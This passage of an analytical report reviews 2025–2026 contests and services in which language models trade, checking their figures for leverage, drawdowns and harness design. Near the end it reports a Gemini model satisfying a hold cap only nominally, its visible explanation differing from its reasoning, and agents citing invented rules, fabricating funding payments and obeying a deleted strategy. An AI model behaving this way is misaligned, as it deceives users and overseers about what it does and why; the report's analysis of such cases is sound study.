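The starting date is uncertain too. Lu and Wang say a testing phase began on 12 November, and the account values they report run from then without a reset. ForkLog reported on 20 November that Gemini had reached $11,743 in Max Leverage and that DeepSeek was down more than $1,000. ForkLog presented these as first-day results, but they may include a week of testing.

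*Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models* (Gairola, January 2026) reported, based on a post on X, that Grok had finished with about $11,060 and was the only model to make a profit. The second claim is wrong if it refers to individual accounts. Six accounts made money and Grok 4.20 had only four, so at least two of the six belonged to other models. The claim could still be true of each model's average across the four versions.

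### Nof1's plans for Season 2

In October 2025, Nof1 said it was close to finalising Season 2 and promised a better prompt, a better harness and more statistical rigour. In May 2026 it was still preparing the season, according to ThinkAdvisor, and planned to let the models search the web, think for longer, use more data and take several steps before acting.

The season had not begun by 27 November 2026, when Sina listed comparisons that Nof1 intends to make in later experiments. Nof1 would give models different kinds of information, such as news and company results, and vary how long the same model reasons before it trades. It would also run longer tests and compare the models with simple strategies such as buying and holding.

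Varying one factor while keeping the model fixed would make it easier to see what causes a change in trading. A buy-and-hold account would show how much of any profit came from market movements. But Sina's list does not include running several accounts of the same model under the same prompt. If Season 2 mainly tests Nof1's own models, as planned, it will show little about the risk-taking of Claude, Gemini or Qwen.

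## Contests in prediction markets and currency trading in 2026

While Nof1 prepared its second season, other organisers ran contests in different markets. Prediction Arena had models bet on real-world events from January to March 2026, and the University of Hong Kong started a currency-trading contest in April.

A prediction-market contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a trader who pays $0.75 for a contract on more than eight inches of snow falling in New York City on a certain day. The trader gains $0.25 if that much snow falls and loses the $0.75 if it doesn't.

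### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market. The contest ran for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models made 2,916 trades, and all six lost money, with returns from −16.0% to −30.8%.

Every 15 to 45 minutes, the harness sent each model current prices, the rules for settling each contract, the model's positions and recent results, and a summary of the patterns in its past wins and losses. The models could search the web and keep notes from one decision to the next. All six chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as share indices, inflation, the Oscars and the temperature in Miami.

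The organisers instructed the models to maximise profit and to trade only when they expected a gain after fees. They also gave advice on position size, and revised the prompt, including this advice, when they saw the models making mistakes. As in Alpha Arena, some of the caution or boldness in the trades may therefore come from the prompt.

The table's returns for the second period are calculated from each account's balances on 14 February and 9 March. The last column is the percentage of profitable positions among those held until the outcome was known.

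| Model | Trades | Return to 14 Feb | Return 14 Feb to 9 Mar | Total return | Largest drawdown | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 30.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | at least 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 25.9% | 41.0% |
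| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% |

The paper reports a maximum drawdown of 18.4% for GPT-5.2, which must be a mistake. The account started at $10,000 and ended at $7,950, so it fell at least 20.5% from its highest value.

The two models that lost most in the first period lost least in the second. Zhang and colleagues mention that the decision whether to keep trading mattered in the second period, so these two may have just traded less. Grok 4.20, which had the best results in Alpha Arena's Season 1.5, led in mid-February and then lost a sixth of its remaining money. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, it had made 10.9% with a largest drawdown of only 4.1%.

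Only five of the 29 series were about weather, but they supplied 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Kalshi contest was largely a test of weather forecasting. They also consider accuracy the main cause of success. Apart from GLM-4.7, the final ranking follows the share of settled positions won. But that share doesn't reflect the price paid for the contracts, so a trader who wins 80% of the time on 90-cent contracts loses money, while one who wins 30% of the time on 20-cent contracts makes money before fees.

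Trading costs also reduced the models' returns. The gap between the buying price and the selling price was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that bought at 50 cents when it could sell only at 48 immediately lost 4% of its stake. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known, and most models lost money on average on these early exits.

### Position sizes and drawdowns

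Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades and lost the most. Its largest single loss was $500, while GPT-5.2, which made more than three times as many trades, never lost more than $124 on a position it held to settlement. Trading rarely was not a sign of caution in this contest. Claude made more trades than any other model, but its largest drawdown was smaller than those of three other models.

GLM-4.7 came first even though its biggest win on a settled position was $18.24 and its biggest loss was $367.80. Zhang and colleagues think it tended to sell quickly when it was ahead and occasionally held a losing position to the end. A trader with that habit would look careful most of the time but still take a large loss now and then.

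Grok 4.20's losses show the danger of holding several related bets. Its account peaked at $11,555 on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. On 11 February, the account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in under five and a half hours because several related bets lost at once. This was the largest single-session fall among the six models. Claude's account fell 2.6% on the same day.

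### The Polymarket accounts

From 9 February to 9 March, the six models also had real money to trade on Polymarket, another prediction market. There they could search the whole exchange for contracts instead of choosing from a fixed list. They could also store general beliefs about markets and write plans for later decisions.

| Model | Return | Trades | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −0.09% | 95 | 10.5% |
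| GPT-5.2 | −0.42% | 127 | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.81% | 155 | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.85% | 18 | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.68% | 86 | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00% | 0 | – |

The models lost 1.1% on average, or 1.4% excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded. Zhang and colleagues highlight Grok 4.20's 71.4% success rate as the highest in the study, but the model still lost money. It made only 18 trades, so the rate must reflect either five wins out of seven or ten out of 14.

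The paper compares the 1.1% loss with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi "over that same period", but its table of results makes the 22.6% figure very unlikely for that period. The average Kalshi account fell about 12%, from $8,620 on 14 February to $7,605 on 9 March. For the loss since 9 February to reach 22.6%, the average account would have had to start at about $9,830 and lose 12% in the first five days. The figure is much closer to the 24.0% average loss over the whole 57 days.

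A fairer comparison is between a loss of about 12% in 23 days on Kalshi and one of 1.1% in 28 days on Polymarket. The gap is still wide, but the models didn't necessarily choose better bets on Polymarket. Together they made about 17 trades a day there, against 51 a day on Kalshi over the full contest, and an account that is mostly cash can't lose much. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models picked better markets or Polymarket's prices were more favourable.

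### Three days of paper trading

Four newer models joined on 6 March with simulated money. By 9 March, GPT-5.4 had gained 1.22% on Kalshi with five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 0.11% with 46, and GLM-5 had lost 4.09% with 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi but gained 6.02% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%.

These results should not be ranked with those of the six live accounts. The simulation filled every order, whereas the exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody would trade at that price. Zhang and colleagues also warn that ordinary market movements could produce a 5% gain or loss in three days, but they present Gemini's 6.02% in their abstract as evidence that a platform's design strongly affects which models succeed. In May 2026, ThinkAdvisor wrote that no one yet knew whether more powerful models would overcome the weaknesses seen in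 such contests, which three days of simulated trading could not show.

### The limits that the software enforced

Prediction Arena's harness enforced several rules regardless of what the models wanted:

- A model could spend at most 15% of its account's value on any one market.
- It could not borrow, add outside money or move funds between accounts.
- Before each trade, the software checked that the account could pay for it, including fees.
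- The only tools were trading, web search and notes, plus market search and planning on Polymarket. The models had no access to files or a command line, and the software rejected calls to any other tool.
- People monitored the system to check that it was working normally, but they did not overrule individual trades.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the 15% limit because a model might otherwise stake everything on one trade, lose it and drop out. They wanted to observe the models over time rather than find out whether one could "make one lucky bet". But they admit that the limit is in tension with their aim to "benchmark intelligence, not just risk-aversion".

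Their example is a contract that costs 60 cents on an event with a 90% chance of happening. The expected profit is 30 cents per contract, or 50% of the stake. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run, recommends staking

(0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 75% of the account.

The limit would allow a model with $10,000 to stake only $1,500. It would gain $1,000 if it was right and lose $1,500 if it was wrong, for an expected profit of $750. If it could stake 75% of its money, its expected profit would be $3,750.

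That calculation assumes the model is right that the probability is 90%. If the true chance were 60%, the bet would have no expected profit, and a model staking 75% of its account would lose that stake four times in ten. The six models' results gave the organisers good reason to prefer the smaller stake.

The limit may rarely have affected the models' choices. The largest loss on a settled position was $928, by Grok 4.20, whose limit never fell below about $1,190. A losing contract pays nothing, so Grok had paid $928 for that position. Some positions that won, or that models sold early, could have been closer to the limit. The paper doesn't report how often the software blocked an order, which would be better evidence.

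The limit also applied to each market separately, so a model could still hold many bets that could fail together. Seven related weather bets could use up an entire account without breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues plan to add checks for such correlations.

### Separating forecasts from bets

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object that Prediction Arena's measure, profit, mixes forecasting accuracy with timing, position size and risk appetite. A model can lose money through poor timing even if it estimates probabilities well, or profit from heavy bets on near-certain events without any information beyond what the market price already reflects.

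In their alternative, models only give probabilities and don't trade. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance, the market price implies 60%, and the event happens. The model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the model beats the market by 0.12. A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate, and it can't improve the score by betting more money.

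A reliable ranking requires many settled predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market. The six live models in Prediction Arena had 700 settled positions on Kalshi, or about 117 each. Many were related bets on the weather, so they are less informative than the same number of independent forecasts.

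*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed prediction-market data, keeping the forecasts fixed and changing the betting. Explicit rules for choosing bets, setting their size and controlling risk materially improved the results. The findings are preliminary and come from a modest sample, but they suggest that a harness with good betting rules could make a model look like a better trader without improving its forecasts.

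A forecasting score does not measure how much a model would stake, which matters for judging risk appetite. Two models that both give an event a 70% chance would score the same, even if one would stake $50 on it and the other $1,500. Prediction Arena records the stakes, but inferring risk appetite from them also requires the probability each model assigned, since a large stake can reflect confidence as well as a taste for risk.

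### The University of Hong Kong's currency contest

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports the first six weeks of Agentic Trader, a contest among ten models. Each started with $100,000 and could trade major currency pairs such as the euro against the dollar, as well as the S&P index and precious metals. All ten had the same tools, market data and leverage settings, and the researchers did not prescribe a strategy.

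The announcement does not establish whether the money was real. It repeatedly refers to "live trading" but says only that the models were connected to live market data and received the same initial capital. It does not mention a broker or real funds at risk. Simulated trading at live prices fits this description, so the results are best treated as paper trading unless the university says otherwise.

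The announcement describes leverage and drawdowns only in words. A dash in the table means that it gives no information.

| Model | Result after six weeks | Trades | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 Plus | +9.9% | 500–800 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Among the top three | 500–800 | Careful risk management |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Among the top three | 500–800 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Near break-even | – | Low exposure, low volatility |
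| GLM | Near break-even | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Substantial loss | Over 1,000 | – |
| MiniMax | Substantial loss | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1% | Over 1,000 | Relatively high leverage, larger drawdown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Over 1,000 | Relatively high leverage, larger drawdown |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | About 200 | – |

The announcement contradicts itself about the winner. It names Qwen as the most profitable model and gives its return, but a later passage credits Kimi K2.5 with "the strongest return over the six-week period". Qwen's lead has better support. The passage about Kimi may refer to return relative to risk, but it doesn't specify this.

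HKU Business School concludes that neither frequent trading nor greater risk reliably led to higher profits. The results fit that conclusion, but six weeks in one set of markets can't show which level of risk would be profitable in the long run, and high leverage would have looked much better if DeepSeek's bets had succeeded.

GPT-5.4's result may reflect prudence, or the model may have found few trades it considered worthwhile. Because it kept its exposure low, it would have finished fairly close to its starting balance even if its predictions had been very good or very bad.

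### What the new contests add to Alpha Arena

Prediction markets provide a clearer check on the models' judgment than cryptocurrency prices do, because bets settle on a definite outcome, such as whether more than eight inches of snow falls. Whether a bitcoin trade makes or loses money can depend on the hour at which the model closes it. The Hong Kong contest extends the comparison from the cryptocurrencies and shares used in Alpha Arena to currencies.

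In Alpha Arena's first season, the models received no news and had little memory, which gave Nof1's critics an obvious explanation for the losses. Prediction Arena gave its models web search, notes and a summary of past mistakes, but all six still lost money on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how much a model searched and how well it did. They did not run the same models without search or notes, so these tools may still have reduced the losses.

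Even without leverage, a losing contract wipes out the whole stake. But the limits on borrowing and position size make the contest a different test of risk-taking, because no model could bet its whole account on one event. The limits probably also help explain why the results were closer together than in Alpha Arena's first season, where the models could use 20x leverage. The best and worst Kalshi accounts finished 15 percentage points apart after eight weeks, compared with 85 points after 17 days in Alpha Arena.

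## Records from thousands of agents trading for users

The contests gave each model only a few accounts, and the organisers wrote the instructions, whereas trading services let thousands of people configure their own agents. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026).

DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds experimental trading systems, has published records from two such services, DX Terminal Pro and its successor, DXAP. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, all from the company, reports on both.

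| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and continuing |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 new memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Model | One version of Qwen3 | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Decisions | 7.5 million | 231,638 |
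| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.045% to 0.145% |

In both systems, users set five sliders from 1 to 5 for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large the trades should be, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. They could also write a strategy in plain language.

### DX Terminal Pro: one model in 3,505 accounts

The agents traded memecoins, joke-themed tokens with no business behind them. At intervals, the contest eliminated the coin with the lowest total value and compensated its holders with tokens of the leading coin.

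Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. DXRG deliberately set a high fee, about 50 times the base rate on Hyperliquid. If the price didn't change, an agent that bought and then sold with its whole balance would lose 4.5%, and 15 such round trips would halve the account.

But falling coin prices probably caused more of the losses than fees did. The agents traded about $20 million, which at 2.3% comes to about $460,000 in fees. Users had deposited more than $6.1 million by the second day, according to a press release from DXRG (2026), so fees were less than 8% of all deposits.

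The median also makes the event look worse than the total does. Users withdrew 92% as much ether as they had deposited, so either some accounts did far better than the median or users withdrew ether that their agents had never traded.

The sliders had a large effect on risk-taking. Barton and colleagues reported in their April paper on the system's controls that agents spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. Agents traded in 2.8% of their decisions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. All of them ran on the same model, though someone who saw only the trades might have thought the cautious and reckless accounts ran on different ones.

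Users who gave concrete instructions, specifying exit conditions or changes to settings, also did better. They ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 users who used the sliders and strategy form but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who gave concrete instructions may have done better because they knew more about trading.

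The 3,505 accounts are also far from independent tests. On 1 March, 1,544 agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but they ran on the same model and saw the same market data, and their buying raised the price and trading volume that other agents saw next. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes.

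Such herding could matter in larger markets. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

### DXAP: mostly simulated trades with leverage

DXAP's agents can use leverage, which makes them more comparable to those in Alpha Arena. They run on a schedule, from every 15 minutes to every four hours, or when a condition they have set is met. Most of their money is simulated, but the data include 5,035 real-money transactions in positions of $14 to $2,000.

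The fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July, assuming a uniform fee of 0.055% per trade. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000. When DXRG checked on 12 July, no user was in profit.

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with 1,961 ordinary traders from Hyperliquid's leaderboard. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, versus 50% of the traders'. The simulation probably overstates the agents' performance, because it fills every order at the quoted price and charges no funding. But a sample from a leaderboard may contain unusually successful traders.

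A small number of people may have configured the agents. The paper attributes the real-money trades to "6 of 19 users". If there were only 19 users in total, each configured about 30 agents on average, so a pattern across dozens of agents could reflect the habits of two or three people.

### Leverage set by configuration

Each step up on a user's risk slider raised an agent's leverage by an average of 0.425, so going from the lowest setting to the highest would raise it by about 1.7, for example from 5x to 6.7x.

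The slider was only part of the configuration. Barton and colleagues found that differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, and differences between trades by the same agent accounted for the other 40%. They calculated the 60% by giving each agent its own average in the statistical model, a method called fixed effects. But an agent's average reflects everything that distinguishes it from the others, including its sliders, prompt version, written strategy and, in a few cases, its language model.

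When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents largely followed it. The rank correlation between requested and actual leverage was 0.836, where 1 would mean that ranking the trades by either one gives the same order. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the harness determines behaviour "more than anything written in strategy text". A specific number in the text seems to have influenced leverage at least as much as the slider did.

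Either way, much of the leverage came from the user and shows little about the model's own risk appetite.

### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

A prudent trader usually takes smaller positions when prices are moving sharply. To test whether DXAP's agents did this, Barton and colleagues measured how much the price had varied from hour to hour over the day before each trade, for 6,400 closed positions. They sorted the positions into six equal groups, from the calmest market to the most volatile.

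| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5x | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5x | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5x | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5x | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5x | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5x | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5x in every group, and the correlation between volatility and leverage was almost zero (−0.001). Positions were somewhat larger in more volatile markets.

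At 5x leverage, a typical hourly move changes the value of the margin by about 1.5% in the calmest group and nearly 9% in the most volatile. To keep the risk the same, an agent that used 5x in the calmest markets would have had to use about 0.9x in the most volatile ones, or shrink its position to match.

Liquidations only partly explain why results were worse in volatile markets. With liquidations excluded, the median return still fell from −0.09% in the calmest group to −0.54% in the most volatile. Some decline was to be expected, because larger price swings make losing trades lose more even at the same leverage.

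The figures show that the agents, as configured, lacked a basic form of prudence, but not whether the fault lay with the model or with users who had asked for a fixed leverage. The analysis pools all the agents, so it could miss some that did adjust their leverage. Barton and colleagues recommend that the order software scale leverage to volatility, instead of relying on a request in the prompt.

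### Where the liquidations happened

Of the 6,400 positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these made up 74% of the gross losses. A single configuration, which held about 11% of the positions, accounted for 128 of the liquidations (62%). Agents with this configuration followed momentum strategies, which bet that a recent price trend will continue, and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum.

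About 18% of the positions with this configuration ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others. Agents with momentum strategies and lower frequency settings took 411 positions, and none were liquidated. At the 18% rate, about 75 of them would have been, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Barton and colleagues conclude that the risk came from users' choices when setting up their agents, not from bad decisions during trading. The data don't fully support this conclusion. Users who want constant trading may also ask for high leverage or volatile coins. If so, a high frequency setting would indicate an aggressive user but not itself cause the liquidations. A few users could also have created all 70 agents with this configuration, and the model still chose the individual trades.

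The simulation understates the risk of liquidation. It liquidates a position when the margin falls to 0.4% of the position's value, whereas Hyperliquid's threshold for bitcoin is 1.25%. Hyperliquid would have liquidated some of the positions that survived in the simulation.

DXRG also tried to make the agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Of the positions opened in those turns, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

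This correlation does not show that stating the distance caused any liquidations. An agent about to open a 20x position, where liquidation is less than 5% away, has more reason to mention the distance than an agent using 2x. Barton and colleagues also read the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. They add that agents chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated the distance, so the calculation does not seem to have made them more cautious. To measure the statement's effect properly, DXRG would have to require it from a random half of otherwise identical agents and compare the two halves.

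Checking the finished order may work better. Barton and colleagues gave a small language model the same information as the trading agents and had it predict which positions would end in liquidation. Without the order, it did no better than a simpler method that used 25 ordinary features of the trade. With the order, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations by flagging the riskiest 10% of positions, while the simpler method caught 57 the same way. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional.

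### When the written strategy and the sliders conflict

A user might set the activity slider to its minimum and then write a strategy that requires constant trading. Barton and colleagues report that the two systems handled such conflicts in opposite ways.

In DX Terminal Pro, the slider affected how often agents traded more than the text did. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded at 3.95% of their decisions when users insisted in writing that they trade, compared with 1.51% otherwise. With one decision every five minutes, that is about 11 trades a day instead of four, still far fewer than the roughly 48 made by agents on the highest setting.

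In DXAP, the written strategy often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than its setting indicated. The paper gives no figures for this, so it is hard to tell how large or common the effect was.

The contrast is less clear-cut than it sounds, because DX Terminal Pro was designed to let a user's text override a slider, depending on the priority the user had given the text. The system's prompt, which the April paper by Barton and colleagues reproduces in part, ranked the sliders below any high-priority strategy that called for immediate action or set a trigger for it, and above only low-priority suggestions.

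Barton and colleagues treat the outcome as a design decision and warn that users see the sliders as commitments. But the two systems also used different versions of Qwen, prompts and trading schedules. To isolate the cause, DXRG would have to run the same conflicting instructions through both harnesses with the same model.

Trading more often than the slider suggests is also weak evidence that an agent lacks restraint, because the user has given two incompatible instructions and the agent must break one. An attempt to exceed the enforced maximum trade size would be stronger evidence.

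### A deleted strategy and invented rules

One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

Barton and colleagues blame the agents' memory, which can preserve old instructions after they have disappeared from the settings. If so, the agent was probably obeying what it took to be a current instruction. The result is just as bad for the user, because deleting a strategy does not stop the agent from trading on it. To prevent this, DX Terminal Pro's prompt instructed agents to treat only the strategies in the current list as binding.

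Agents also invented facts and rules. Some in DXAP claimed to have earned funding payments, although the simulation paid none. In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, agents cited invented rules, such as "Rule A", in 57% of decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after DXRG removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the agents that past decisions were not precedents and banned made-up rules.

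The problem returned in live trading. Fabrications appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, even though the prompt did not change during the event. They were far more common in decisions not to trade, appearing in 41% to 54% of them, and this share did not fall over time. An agent that refuses to trade because of "Rule A" may look disciplined even though no one gave it that rule.

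Agents also misinterpreted real limits. When an early prompt allowed them to "allocate up to 33%" to a coin, some treated 33% as a target and traded repeatedly to get back to it. DXRG also tried setting minimums for how often agents should decide not to trade. The agents treated these as targets too, and those on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order.

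### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Barton and colleagues conclude that the harness and its settings influenced the agents' behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. Their best evidence comes from cases where they could isolate one feature of the harness.

DXAP shows its agents a list of the three coins that have risen most. The agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was not on the list. The two coins were in similar market conditions, so being on the list probably caused the difference.

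The April paper has a similar example from the tests before launch. When a sentence about the 2.3% fee was moved from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The wording, model and market stayed the same.

These results show that small changes to a harness can have large effects, but they can't show that the harness matters more than the model, because the model hardly varied. DX Terminal Pro used one model throughout, and 86 of the 91 agents active in DXAP on 22 July used Qwen3.7-plus. A study that varies the settings and keeps the model fixed will attribute most differences to the settings. Alpha Arena instead ran six models in one harness, and Gemini traded six times as often as Claude.

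DXRG also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it builds harnesses, not the underlying models. A study by the company Hygentra, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), likewise emphasises the controls around the company's four agents. Hygentra's software executed those agents' exits. In DXRG's favour, Barton and colleagues report heavy losses and retract three of their earlier findings. Outsiders can check DX Terminal Pro's trades on the blockchain, but DXRG has released only summaries of the DXAP records.

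The group compared several models on recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, but models that decide similarly well could still take very different amounts of risk. *TrustTrade* (2026) supports the opposite view. Its experiments gave different agents the same market conditions and found that "model-specific decision processes" strongly shaped the results.

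A fairer comparison has to vary both the model and the harness. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran five models in each of four harnesses, using simulated portfolios at live prices in August and September 2025. It concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. With GPT-4.1, for example, returns on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% to +40.8% depending on the harness.

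But the model also made a large difference. In the harness where GPT-4.1 lost 38.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 21.9% trading the same shares. These were older models, and luck could have greatly affected the results over only two months of daily decisions.

One of the four harnesses produced the same return with all five models, to two decimal places, on each of the four assets. Qian and colleagues say its structure, in which 16 specialised agents report to two managers, reduces the differences between models. Returns that match this exactly suggest that the choice of model had no effect on the trades. If so, that harness's 29.15% loss on Tesla can't be used to judge any of the five models' appetite for risk.

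## Whether agents kept to their stated plans and rules

Alpha Arena provides a more direct check than DXRG's records of whether models followed their own plans, because each model wrote its own exit plans. In two studies from 2026, people wrote the rules. One is an audit by the company Hygentra of its own agents, and the other is an academic experiment with a written rulebook.

### Exit plans in Alpha Arena

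At the last of the 443 checks during Claude's October bitcoin trade, the price was $142.50 short of the profit target. Claude reviewed its three open trades, confirmed that no cancelling condition applied, and left the standing order in place to close the trade.

Claude held throughout, as planned, but this was a weak test of whether it would keep to its plan. The plan was to cancel the trade if the momentum index fell below 40. The index rose from 45 around the time of purchase to 59 at the end, so the plan only ever required holding. A reading of 39 while the trade was making money would have been a harder test. The 443 decisions were also not independent, because every prompt repeated the plan. Claude did pass up an earlier, smaller profit, which it could have taken at any check.

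The harness allowed a model only to hold or close an open trade, so the model could not widen a stop-loss to put off a loss. It could break its plan only by closing early or by ignoring its own cancelling condition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro closed positions early more often than the other models in the trial runs, and Nof1 was still investigating why. Nof1 did not report how often this happened or whether the early exits saved money. Closing a position early reduces exposure, so it can be prudent even when it breaks the plan. The early exits may also help explain why Gemini traded so much.

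Other models had trouble interpreting their own plans. GPT-5 used the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" in a plan, presumably meaning that the price should rise back above its 20-period moving average. Later it was unsure how to apply the phrase, which doesn't specify whether the average covers three-minute or four-hour prices. This was partly because the harness showed GPT-5 its plan but not the reasoning behind it.

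Qwen3 30B-A3B, a much smaller model than the first-season winner, Qwen3 Max, entered a trade at 4,463.70 and planned to take profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)". This was an arithmetic mistake, since that price was only 0.3% above entry and a 0.5% gain would have meant about 4,486. The model noticed the mismatch, hesitated, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

Qu and Chen found a broader version of the problem in *CLQT* (2026), a test of agents that manage portfolios. The agents' decisions agreed with market signals but often did not follow the agents' written analysis. The gap appeared in two groups of agents and with two different judges.

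### The cap on consecutive holds

Nof1 also reported that a model got around a rule in a test version of the harness. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than the Gemini in the contest. The test version showed the model its earlier actions, gave it a one-line "think" field for explaining each decision, and offered an extra action for setting a trading plan. It also temporarily limited the model to three "hold" decisions in a row.

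After three holds, Flash's internal reasoning contained a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. Flash then used the plan-setting action, wrote a neutral justification in the "think" field, and immediately went back to holding. Nof1 described this as complying with "the letter but not the intent" of the cap, and classed it as deception because the visible explanation differed from the internal reasoning.

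Flash's sequence of actions supports the first charge. If Flash had really changed its plan, it would probably have done something different next, but it immediately resumed what it had been doing. This evidence doesn't depend on the reasons the model gave.

The cap was a bad rule for a trader. At the contest's pace of one decision every two to three minutes, a model would have had to do something other than hold every eight to twelve minutes. Meeting the cap with trades the size of its whole account would have cost it 5% to 8% of the account per day in fees alone. Claude would have had to interrupt its bitcoin trade about 110 times. Nof1's description includes no requirement that setting a plan lead to a trade, so Flash may have used an option that the rules left open, as a sensible human trader might have done.

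It is harder to establish whether Flash meant to deceive anyone. A one-line summary must omit most of the reasoning, so a neutral one is not necessarily a lie. Nof1 quoted neither the summary nor the reasoning. Even the internal reasoning might not show Flash's motives. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which analysed the reasoning of Gemini traders, warns that such text "need not faithfully reflect the computation that drives the decision".

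Flash could also have misread the cap as a requirement to restate its plan every fourth turn. Its complaint about not being able to hold makes this less likely, because it suggests that Flash understood the cap.

The most plausible reading is that Flash exploited a loophole in a bad rule, perhaps without intending to hide it. But this is one anecdote from a test run, and Nof1 did not say how often it happened. A proper experiment would repeat the situation many times, with and without the cap, and add an instruction that plan changes must be genuine. If Flash still made nominal changes despite that instruction, it would be breaking a rule, not just exploiting a loophole.

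### Hygentra's audit of its own agents

The October 2026 audit by Naja and colleagues covers far more trades. Hygentra's four agents, each with a different strategy, closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026. Of these, 483 (18%) involved real orders on Hyperliquid, beginning on 21 July, and the rest were simulated. Hygentra was studying its own product, which it wants to sell to small investors and brokers. But it published the trade data, so outsiders can repeat most of the calculations.

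Hygentra's staff wrote prompts that configured each agent's strategy, stop-loss, profit target and limit of five open positions. Within that framework, the model chose the asset, direction, stop-loss and target, and the company's trading engine carried out the entries and exits. The table gives the result of each of the audit's five tests, with a judgment of what it mainly reflects.

| Test | Result | Mainly reflects |
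|---|---|---|
| Losses stay within the declared stop-loss | 97.5% of gross loss did | Engine |
| Stop-loss distance is stable in calm and volatile markets | Same for three agents, narrower in volatile markets for one | Prompt and model |
| Stop-loss distance does not widen after losses | It never did | Prompt and model |
| Agents do not trade more after losses | No increase found | Partly the way the test works |
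| No more than five open positions | 23 of 24 runs complied | Unclear |

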